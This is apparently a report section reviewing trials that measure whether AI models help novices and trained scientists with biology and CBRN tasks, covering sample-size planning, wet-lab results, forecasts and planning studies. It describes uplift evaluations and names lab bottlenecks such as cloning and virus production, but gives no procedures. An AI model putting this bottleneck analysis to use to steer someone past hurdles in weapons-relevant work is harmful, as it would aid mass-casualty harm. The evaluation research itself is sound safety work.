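Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two success rates:

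n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people per arm, and p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and z₂ depends on the power. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, they are 1.96 and 0.84. A two-sided test looks for a difference in either direction, and the 5% level means that if the AI has no effect, there is a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it does.

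Suppose researchers expect 5% of people to succeed without AI and 15% with it:

n = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.10² = 7.85 × 0.175 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 137

The trial needs about 137 people per arm, or 274 in all. If the team expects 10% to drop out, it should recruit about 153 per arm. The formula is an approximation, and Gan advises using it only when each arm is expected to have at least five successes and five failures. Here the control arm is expected to have about seven successes, which is just enough.

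The next table applies the formula to other success rates. Its last column uses a stricter 0.5% threshold, which the 2026 guidelines recommend.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per arm, 5% threshold | People per arm, 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 137 | 233 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 732 |
| 45% | 55% | 389 | 659 |
| 1% | 3% | 765 | 1,298 |

Halving the expected gain from 10 points to 5 roughly triples the required sample, so a trial planned around an optimistic estimate may be too small to detect the real gain. Many trials are much smaller than required. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people who ran them, and the median study had 110 participants. A study of that size, divided into two arms, would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%.

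The last row of the table shows the floor effect. AI triples the success rate, as it does in the first row, but the trial needs more than five times as many people because successes are rare. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, so actual rates of around 6% gave their trial much less statistical power than planned. A pilot study can reveal this problem early, but it has to be fairly large. If the true rate is 5%, a 20-person pilot has a 36% chance of producing no successes. If the pilot suggests a floor, researchers can allow more time, choose an easier task or make an earlier milestone the primary outcome. Several practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues favoured measuring sub-tasks for this reason. An earlier milestone is a good substitute only if people who reach it are more likely to finish the task.

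### Why interactions need more people

In a two-by-two design, the interaction is the extra gain when AI has both roles. It is harder to measure than the average effect of AI advice. The average effect compares one half of the participants with the other half, while the interaction compares two differences, each between two quarters of the participants. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, shows that this doubles the uncertainty. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect therefore takes four times as many participants. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, the trial needs 16 times as many.

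A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect would have only 10% power to detect an interaction half that size. When such an interaction did turn out statistically significant, its estimate would be, on average, more than three times the true size. A significant interaction from a small trial is therefore probably exaggerated.

The factor of 16 does not apply to every case, because some interactions are large. Extending the sample-size formula to four arms gives these numbers for the three invented patterns in the earlier two-by-two table:

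- Both needed, with an interaction of 48 points: about 15 people per arm
- Knowledge, with an interaction of 12 points: about 330 people per arm
- Execution, with an interaction of 3 points: about 5,200 people per arm

Fifteen people are too few for the formula to be accurate, but even a modest trial could detect an interaction of 48 points. A trial of ordinary size would have little chance of measuring the 3-point interaction, and researchers would lose little by not trying to measure it.

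### Reading a null result

A non-significant result does not settle whether the AI had an effect. A 95% confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect.

In Hong and colleagues' trial, the completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The AI could therefore have cut completion to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Given the control arm's rate of 6.6%, the interval corresponds to a completion rate with AI of about 2% to 17%. This is good evidence against a fivefold increase but poor evidence against a doubling. Researchers should settle before a trial how large an increase would change a decision, because whether a result like this is reassuring depends on that figure.

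A team that wants to show that an effect is small can plan an equivalence test. The team first states the largest effect it would regard as unimportant, then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Ruling out even a 5-point rise takes a large trial. If the true success rate is 5% in both arms, the team needs about 300 people per arm for an 80% chance of doing so.

Some researchers respond to a null result by calculating the trial's power afterwards. Gan argues that this adds almost nothing if they use the observed effect, because the test result already determines the answer. Hong and colleagues instead calculated their trial's chance of detecting a chosen effect, given the control arm's success rate. They found only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which is useful to know because it shows that the trial could easily have missed an effect of that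 size.

Even a narrow interval applies only to the task and conditions of the trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome does not rule out uplift on the others. They added that safety decisions often depend on how well people will use a model after a few years of practice, while a trial measures how well they use it now.

### The 2026 guidelines

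*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines, which draw on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Researchers who follow them register their plans in advance, report effect sizes with confidence intervals, and describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of as significant or not significant.

The guidelines' strictest change is to lower the p-value threshold for significance from the usual 0.05 to 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the AI had no effect. The guidelines allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They justify the stricter threshold on the grounds that false positives in a young field can set bad precedents.

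The stricter 0.005 threshold raises the required sample by about 70%, from 137 to 233 per arm in the main example. A team that applies it with only 137 per arm will miss more real effects. For a hazardous task that may be the worse mistake, because a missed uplift could lead a company to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards. Gan notes that researchers sometimes choose a looser threshold when missing an effect is the greater concern. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test at the 5% level, which can detect only improvement and needs fewer people. The 0.005 threshold makes more sense for announcing that AI causes uplift than for deciding that a model is safe, where the upper end of the interval matters more.

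The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI trials. They call for expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses them to design studies or set policy.

### Cost, staffing and timing

METR puts the cost of Hong and colleagues' trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. That is comparable to the cost of major biology benchmarks, two of which METR estimates at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so each additional participant should cost less than the average. METR considers finding skilled people, especially those good at running operations, a bigger obstacle than money. The trial needed the full attention of four people for more than a year.

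Timing is harder to fix. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and four leading AI models came out during that time. Companies typically plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after its training ends, which is too short for a trial like this. The participants finished in August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, newer models had replaced the ones they had used. Researchers would have to recruit new people to repeat the trial on a new model, whereas they can rerun a benchmark within days.

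METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. The first trial makes the next one easier to plan because it found a success rate of 6.6% for novices without AI. To detect a rise of 15 percentage points from that rate, a trial would need about 81 people per arm, which is close to the size of the first trial.

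The proposal depends on companies being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release if a later trial finds a problem. A company can do this when it runs the model on its own servers, but not once it has published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), because it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

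## Laboratory trials in which the AI advises and a person does the work

Few studies have put novices in a real laboratory with an AI adviser. By far the largest is Active Site's trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, where people with AI finished the whole workflow no more often than people with only the internet. The AI users gained most on a task known for its hands-on difficulty, and did no better on one that depended heavily on choices made at a computer. This pattern doesn't fit well with the explanation that the AI gave people the knowledge but they lacked the manual skill.

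### How the Active Site trial worked

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. About half studied a biological science and a third studied another science or technical subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group, so both groups started with the same training. The study then ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

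The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring very small volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together they model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so that nobody could combine them into something dangerous. The main outcome measure was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production).

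The participants received no instruction in the tasks. They were given a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant. They had to find a method, choose the materials, do the work and decide whether to try again, with no limit on attempts. The AI arm could ask any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI any question, and could also use the internet. The AI could therefore help with knowledge, planning and checking, but the novices always did the laboratory work themselves. Scientists who did not know which participants had used AI graded the samples.

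### Results by task

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant when the analysis includes all participants, though cell culture comes closest. AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, counting people who never succeeded as taking the full period, and they made a median of three attempts instead of four.

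Because so few people finished the core workflow, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies in that range. If 10% of novices complete a task without AI, about 14% would complete it with AI, and plausibly anywhere from 7% to 26%. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

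For the core workflow, the same model estimates a multiplier of 1.32, even though slightly fewer AI users finished (four, against five in the other arm). Those counts provide very little evidence on their own, so the estimate depends mostly on the individual tasks, where successes were more common and the AI arm usually did better. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, and it assumes that the five tasks are a fair sample of laboratory work. The estimate is better evidence against a very large effect than for a small one.

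Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. At every step except the final one of cloning, more AI users than internet users succeeded. But the steps are not independent. Anyone who completed the fourth step of a task also counts at the first three, so if AI merely persuades more people to start, the AI group can stay ahead at every later step. The 22 comparisons are therefore closer to four pieces of evidence, one per task. In a separate analysis of how far people got, the estimated probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96% for each task.

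### Where the novices got stuck

Of the 76 people without AI, 42 (55%) taught themselves cell culture within eight weeks, although biologists often describe it as something people learn from a mentor because it takes sterile technique and an eye for whether cells look healthy. Hong and colleagues call this rate much higher than anticipated, but they had assumed a similar one, 53%, when they chose the sample size. A skill that more than half of novices can learn from websites and videos in two months is not much of a barrier. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that "tacit knowledge" includes some abilities that people learn fairly quickly.

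The AI arm's lead on cell culture, 13.5 percentage points, was its largest on any task. One possible reason, based on the chat transcripts, is that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for it. Good instructions may have left them more time to practise or prevented failures unrelated to manual skill.

Cloning went differently. Participants had to work out which materials would produce the right result, and the models, whose role was to supply that knowledge, often gave wrong answers. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than internet users, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Rodriguez and colleagues' recount, which cut the number of AI users with workable choices from 56 to 29, suggests that the bad advice did more harm than the original analysis showed.

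The cloning problem probably explains much of the main result. In its summary, Active Site treats the chance of finishing as the product of the chances for the three core tasks. Multiplying the observed rates for the internet arm gives only about 1%, but 6.6% finished. The same people tended to succeed at more than one task, partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

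Nine people without AI succeeded at virus production, and five of them finished the whole workflow. With AI, 14 succeeded but only four finished, so ten fell short, compared with four without AI. Since these people had already got through cell culture, most of the ten must not have completed cloning. The numbers are small, and the people who succeeded at virus production may differ between the two arms.

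Virus production would have become the bottleneck if better advice had solved cloning. Even if all 14 people in the AI arm who managed virus production had also succeeded at cloning, only 18% of the arm would have finished, because the other 63 did not manage virus production. That share could have been somewhat higher if people had used the time they saved on cloning for virus production. The trial gives less information about why people failed at virus production than about why they failed at cloning.

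### How people used the AI

Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Over the eight weeks, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short chunks of text that models process). Forty percent never uploaded a picture, though a photograph is often the easiest way for a novice to show what has gone wrong.

Heavier use of the AI did not predict success at cell culture. The odds ratio was 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra use (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73), so heavy use could have been moderately harmful or very helpful. Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because participants chose how much to use the AI. People who are struggling may ask more questions, which would make the AI seem less useful than it is. The only trait that Hong and colleagues found to predict success was the score on a test of nonverbal reasoning.

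Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This may be because people learn manual techniques better by watching than by reading. It may also mean that the control group already had good teaching for the hands-on parts, which left less for the AI to add. The comparison may slightly understate how helpful AI was, because people who used several models may have split their praise among them.

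Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, AI users came to think the AI had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to difficult work.

### What a third arm could settle

The trial's two arms can't show why the AI's help fell short. Several explanations remain, and each would need a different comparison.

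| Explanation | Evidence for it | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gave wrong advice | Wrong materials in cloning | Experts carry out the AI's instructions |
| Novices asked badly or missed errors | 40% never uploaded a picture | An expert questions the AI for the novice |
| Novices lacked hands-on skill | Both arms rated video most helpful | Novices follow instructions that experts have checked |
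| Eight weeks was too short | AI users got further but rarely finished | Both arms get more time |

The most useful third arm would have a human expert advise the novices. If this advice raised cloning success from 16% to 46%, for instance, about 35 people per arm would be enough to detect the gain.

Such a gain could mean either that the AI lacked the knowledge or that the novices failed to draw it out, because a human expert also notices when a novice asks the wrong question. In a fourth arm, an expert could put the novices' problems to the AI and pass on its replies unchanged. If those novices did as well as the ones with a human adviser, the AI had the knowledge and the novices working with it directly had failed to draw it out.

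### Expected and observed success rates

Almost everyone expected more people to finish than did. Hong and colleagues based their sample size on pilot simulations. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before they saw it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

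| Source | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planning error came from cloning and virus production, where Hong and colleagues had assumed that 58.5% and 42% of people without AI would succeed, but only 18% and 12% did. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the observed rates, perhaps because experts forget how hard these tasks are for beginners. But their median forecasts imply that AI multiplies success by about 1.3, which is closer to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 than the superforecasters' factor of two. The differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain because each group was small.

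The trial lost most of its statistical power because success rates were low. With about 75 people per arm, it should have had a 90% chance of detecting the rise the team planned for. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%, it had only a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

The team could have caught the problem by collecting forecasts earlier. Under the trial's own statistical assumptions, the superforecasters' median predictions implied a need for about 280 people per arm. But Active Site only approached the forecasters in August 2025, when the laboratory work was nearly over. Asking for predictions before setting the sample size would be an easy way to check whether a pilot is too optimistic.

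The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. They evidently saw the laboratory result as relevant to real risk, but expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to raise that risk only about twofold.

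### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common exercise that takes about three days. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model with its "deep research" feature. Anyone who failed could try once more.

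| Outcome | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If the AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in favour of the AI arm about a quarter of the time. By the end, the number of people who had succeeded differed by one between the arms. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word a prompt. This role leakage makes the final success rates a poor guide to what the novices could have done alone.

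The day-by-day record is more informative than the totals. Eight of the nine failures across both arms and both attempts happened on the second day, and everyone who got past that day completed the third. One person in each arm passed every daily check but had no detectable protein at the end. These two could not tell from their daily results that the work had failed, and a study that stopped at the daily checks would have counted them as successes.

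Watching participants revealed problems that success rates would have missed. In preparatory sessions, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, expecting novices to prefer this to text. The novices found it distracting and used written instructions instead. ChatGPT also repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The text-only set-up in the main pilot seemed to fix this, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed down the work.

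The red button mistake is an error of knowledge that appears only at the bench. The model may correctly describe what a type of machine does and would get full marks on a written test, but a novice needs to know which control to use on the particular machine in front of them. Chat transcripts alone might not reveal the mistake, because a reader can't see the machine.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should aim for rich description rather than statistical significance. They recommend splitting the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and recording the mistakes made in each. This is good advice for finding a bottleneck, but observation can't show how much AI changes the success rate. Ten people were enough to discover the red-button problem, but far too few to tell how often such errors cause failure. A large trial could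 both find bottlenecks and measure AI's effect on the success rate by closely observing a random sample of its participants.

### Trained scientists carrying out an AI's suggestions

Results can be very different when an expert does the lab work. In OpenAI's 2025 project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, trained scientists carried out GPT-5's changes to a harmless cloning procedure. The best combination of changes yielded 79 times as many correct products as the original procedure from the same amount of starting DNA. In Active Site's trial, cloning was the only one of the five tasks on which the AI arm did worse than the internet arm.

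The difference came from the experts' reliable checking as well as their skilled execution. GPT-5 proposed 44 versions of one part of the procedure over five rounds, receiving the best results after each round, and 13 versions of another part in a single round. The scientists measured them all, so a bad suggestion led to one failed test, whereas a novice who believed a wrong answer could lose weeks before finding out. The 79-fold figure reflects only the best versions. When the scientists retested the eight best versions from the first part, many showed smaller gains than before.

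GPT-5 was improving a procedure that already worked, while the novices had to get one working from nothing. The novices also had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of their trial.

OpenAI's project also had no control group. Nobody knows how much the same scientists would have improved the procedure with 57 ideas of their own, so the 79-fold gain does not measure uplift. The result does show that a 2025 model could produce valuable laboratory plans when competent people carried out and tested them. That makes it harder to blame the novices' failures on the limits of AI knowledge in general, but GPT-5's success on one procedure does not mean the novices got sound advice on another.

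### The UK institute's findings on troubleshooting

UK AISI reports that, in its internal studies, people without laboratory experience could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had an AI model, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The institute's report gives no success rates and no comparison with people who had only the internet. In Active Site's trial, 55% of people without AI succeeded at cell culture, so novices' success with AI is weak evidence of uplift without a control group.

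The finding about heavier use seems to contradict Active Site's, but neither study assigned people to use the AI more or less. Both associations could be real if the tasks or the advice differed. People may also ask the AI more because they are making progress or because they are stuck. Researchers could test the effect of heavier use by randomly choosing some AI users to receive extra coaching or a reminder to consult the model before each step.

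On written troubleshooting questions, human experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions that included photographs of problems a novice might meet. This help would be especially valuable in the checking role, where a beginner can't tell whether a result is normal. But each question presents a problem that someone has already noticed and described. In the laboratory, the novice has to notice the problem, decide to ask about it, and send a useful picture. Of Active Site's AI users, 40% never uploaded a picture, so they got no benefit from the models' ability to interpret images.

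UK AISI also found that non-experts wrote more workable virology protocols with AI, but that result concerns plans on paper.

### Newer models and experienced participants

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that uses 2026 models or one that measures uplift among experienced scientists. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relies on the 153-person trial for its evidence about novices doing laboratory work, and describes the findings on laboratory tasks as mixed. Reflection, an AI developer, says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. The trial it has published so far involved no laboratory work.

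Most recent evidence comes from tests of the AI itself. In OpenAI's November 2026 benchmark, for example, agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Such tests can show whether the advice has improved, as Rodriguez and colleagues found it had for cloning, but they can't show whether novices would ask for it or manage to follow it.

Experienced participants have more hands-on skill than novices and can spot bad advice, so the same model might help them more. But they may also need the advice less, and only a trial can show which effect is larger. METR (2026) argues that researchers should start piloting such trials now because they will be harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when a team is attempting something new instead of following an established method.

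Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected little change for novices. After they saw the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would finish a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The 2026 figure looks low, because wrong cloning advice was a major obstacle and newer models no longer make several of those errors. If better advice had let everyone who succeeded at virus production finish, 18% of the AI arm would have finished. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 18% would take about 125 people per arm. A repeat with 77 per arm would have only about a 60% chance of detecting it.

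## Planning trials that stop before execution

In a planning trial, people answer questions or write a plan, and nobody carries the plan out. Researchers mark the answers against a key or ask experts to grade the plan. This is cheaper and quicker than laboratory work, and for some tasks it is the only acceptable method, since researchers can't let participants build a weapon to test their plan.

Planning trials are also useful alongside laboratory trials. If AI improves people's plans a lot but their laboratory results only a little, something between the plan and the result is limiting them. It may be the hands-on work, or the difficulty of using advice under real conditions, where novices have to work out what to ask and a wrong answer can waste a week.

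### The first trials

The first controlled trials found little benefit from AI. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2024 OpenAI test with 100 participants found at most a mild gain in accuracy from GPT-4 over the internet alone, and the gain was not statistically significant. A RAND report from the same year compared teams that planned a biological attack with and without AI and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were (p = 0.64). Gupta and colleagues add that RAND used models from the summer of 2023 and had only 15 teams. A trial that small could easily miss a real gain.

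Several later trials have found clear gains. Better models are probably part of the reason, though these trials also used different tasks and often more people.

### Novices answering biology questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had a science background and could program, did longer computer tasks, usually one each. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People with AI could consult several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

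AI raised accuracy about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's abstract describes the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Its 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%, starting from 5%.

The AI users did better on seven of the eight task sets. The exception was a long virology design task, where they scored 53% and the control group scored 58%. Everyone who did this task received the main published paper on the subject, so the control group already had much of the knowledge that AI could have added. The result is consistent with the task being knowledge-gated, meaning that AI's advantage should disappear once both groups know what to do. It is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

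Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the task sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for example, the novices averaged 41% and the experts 31%. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have scored higher with more time.

Novices with AI were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the control group. A confident mistake loses one mark on a written test, but in a laboratory the novice would go on to act on it.

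The main weakness is that only ten people answered the six sets of written questions. They answered many questions, so the study covers a wide range of biology, but ten people are too few to reliably measure how much people differ in their ability to use AI.

### Why AI alone often beat a novice with AI

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone on most of the questions. On most task sets that allowed the comparison, the best model scored higher than the novices who had AI.

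The gap between a model's score alone and the score of a novice using it measures how much of the model's ability the novice failed to draw out. There is no physical work to get wrong, so a novice who pasted each question into a model and copied out the reply would score about as well as the model. A novice who scores lower must have asked badly, taken an answer from the wrong model or overruled a correct one.

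lost elicitation = score of AI alone − score of novice with AI

| Task set | Novice with AI | AI alone | Lost elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | 23.9 points |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) | 18.3 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | −0.2 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | −6.7 points |

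The first two rows somewhat overstate the loss because they compare novices with the best model, which the researchers picked after seeing the scores. A novice with several models had no way of knowing which one to trust. The loss would be smaller against an average model.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short-answer questions, the novices did better than any model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with an AI is especially useful on open-ended questions. But a few participants found questions from the set posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data on the set early, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from the web.

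The participants' notes give some idea of how they lost points elsewhere. About 83% of AI users tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models' answers. People who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, which suggests the others sometimes rejected correct answers. Refusals probably explain little of the loss, since about 90% of AI users gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

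Deferring to the AI pays only when the AI is right, which it often wasn't about the cloning materials in Active Site's trial.

Lost elicitation matters for forecasting because it can shrink even if the models' knowledge doesn't improve. This could happen if people get better at using AI, or if a company releases an agent that prompts itself with the right questions.

### Comparing the gain with laboratory results

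Accuracy rose about 3.5 times in Zhang and colleagues' study, while Active Site's trial produced a pooled estimate that AI multiplies success at a laboratory task by 1.42. An obvious explanation is that the novices got good advice but then failed at the hands-on work.

The chain model shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose AI raises the chance of a workable plan from 5% to 17%, and people execute a workable plan successfully half the time in both groups. Success then rises from 2.5% to 8.5%. Difficult execution has halved the gain in percentage points, from 12 to 6, but people with AI are still 3.4 times as likely to succeed. To get from there to 1.42, something else has to differ between the two settings:

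- The people who owe their workable plan to AI may be worse at carrying it out than those who could have written one themselves.
- AI advice may be less useful at the bench, because the novice has to notice and describe the problem first.
- People with only the internet may find good methods for themselves when they have eight weeks, which leaves AI less to add.

The two studies also differ in other ways. The first used questions with fixed answers, while the second set a goal and left people to find a method. Ten people without a science background answered most of the questions in the first, whereas most participants in the second were undergraduates, many of them studying biology. The studies used overlapping but not identical sets of models. Any of these differences could produce a gap between the results, so the comparison is a reason to look for a bottleneck in execution but only weak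 evidence of one.

A single trial could give a much better answer. Researchers could grade each person's plan before the laboratory work starts, then give a randomly chosen half of the participants a version corrected by an expert. Planning was the bottleneck if the corrected plans raise success a lot, and execution was if they hardly help. Rodriguez and colleagues' recount of the cloning results came close to this grading step, since it separated people whose choices could have worked from the rest.

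### Writing a protocol

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Writing one is closer to real planning than answering questions is, because the writer has to choose the steps. UK AISI asked non-experts to write protocols for a virology procedure and found that the odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher with AI than with the internet alone (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

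How much this matters depends on the success rate without AI, which the institute's report does not give. The table shows what the odds ratio would mean for three hypothetical values of that rate.

| Feasible protocols, internet only | Feasible protocols, with AI | Range from the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 20% | 54% | 41% to 66% |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% |

AI would make people about four times as likely to write a feasible protocol at the lowest starting rate, and 1.6 times as likely at the highest. Even the bottom of each range is a clear improvement, so the finding that AI helps people write protocols looks solid.

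The institute also scored protocols written by AI models on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. To validate the scores, it tested selected protocols in a laboratory, and it reports that they proved feasible.

Few planning studies include a check of this kind, but this one covers only protocols that the AI wrote itself, not those that non-experts wrote with AI, which may contain different mistakes. The report doesn't say how many protocols the institute tried or whether any had low scores. Testing only high-scoring protocols can reveal scores that are too generous, but not protocols that would work despite a low score.

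### Amazon's study of creating and revising plans

A person can use AI to write a plan from scratch or to improve an existing one. In a 2026 study for Amazon, Gupta and colleagues measured these two uses separately. Their 527 participants wrote plans for invented chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack scenarios, and experts graded the plans blind.

The team wanted people with a little technical training, so it limited participants by their coursework. For the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant subject, but could not have finished a degree in it. The nuclear scenario had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. The results therefore leave out most complete beginners, as well as trained specialists, who might use the same model quite differently.

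Each field had three groups of between 35 and 49 people.

| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plans with the internet only | Revises the plan with the model |
| Control only | Plans with the internet only | Takes no part |
| Treatment only | Plans with the model | Takes no part |

Gupta and colleagues call the gain from creating a plan with AI "generative uplift". They measure it as the difference between the treatment-only group and everyone who planned without the model on the first day. They call the gain from revising a plan with AI "revisionist uplift" and measure it as the difference between the crossover group's first-day and second-day plans.

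Nobody revised a plan without the model. Most people can improve a plan given a second day, and the measure of revision counts that improvement as help from the AI. A fourth group that revised with only the internet would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra day.

Gupta and colleagues counted AI assistance as "material uplift" only if creating plans with AI and revising them with AI both improved the same measure of plan quality. Each gain had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. It also had to be at least 10% of the scale, meaning one point on a scale from 0 to 10 or ten percentage points on an estimated probability.

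Only the radiological plans met this threshold. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. In the chemical scenario, revising with the model improved the operational side of the plans but not the technical side. Amazon then added safety training and stronger filters, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the threshold when retested.

In at least one field, the model significantly improved plans in one use, creating or revising, and significantly worsened them in the other. This could happen if a model helps someone with no plan get started but leads someone with a sound plan to replace the good parts. A trial that measured only one use would have missed the opposite effect in the other.

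The joint threshold guards well against false alarms, but it handles such cases badly because it counts a model that helps with only one of the two uses as giving no material uplift. Real users can choose whichever way of working suits them, so a large gain in either should concern a company deciding whether to release the model. Requiring two significant results also makes real gains easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a gain and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. They are not independent, because both use the crossover group's first-day plans. If that group happened to do badly on the first day, both gains would look too large.

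Experts also rated the model's instruction and judged it expert level or better in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological cases, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Good advice produces uplift only if people couldn't have found it elsewhere and manage to use it, and grading the AI's answers alone can't establish either condition.

### Trained biologists in developers' system cards

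The newest evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial in which biologists with doctoral-level training had 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Six had only the internet, ten had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also worked alone as an agent in five further runs.

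The graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 on average, and those written with Opus 4.6 had 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the internet-only group. The lower average shows that the plans are improving, but even the best protocol had two critical failures, so anyone who followed one of these protocols to the letter would fail. A skilled person might catch some of the mistakes, but Anthropic warns that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

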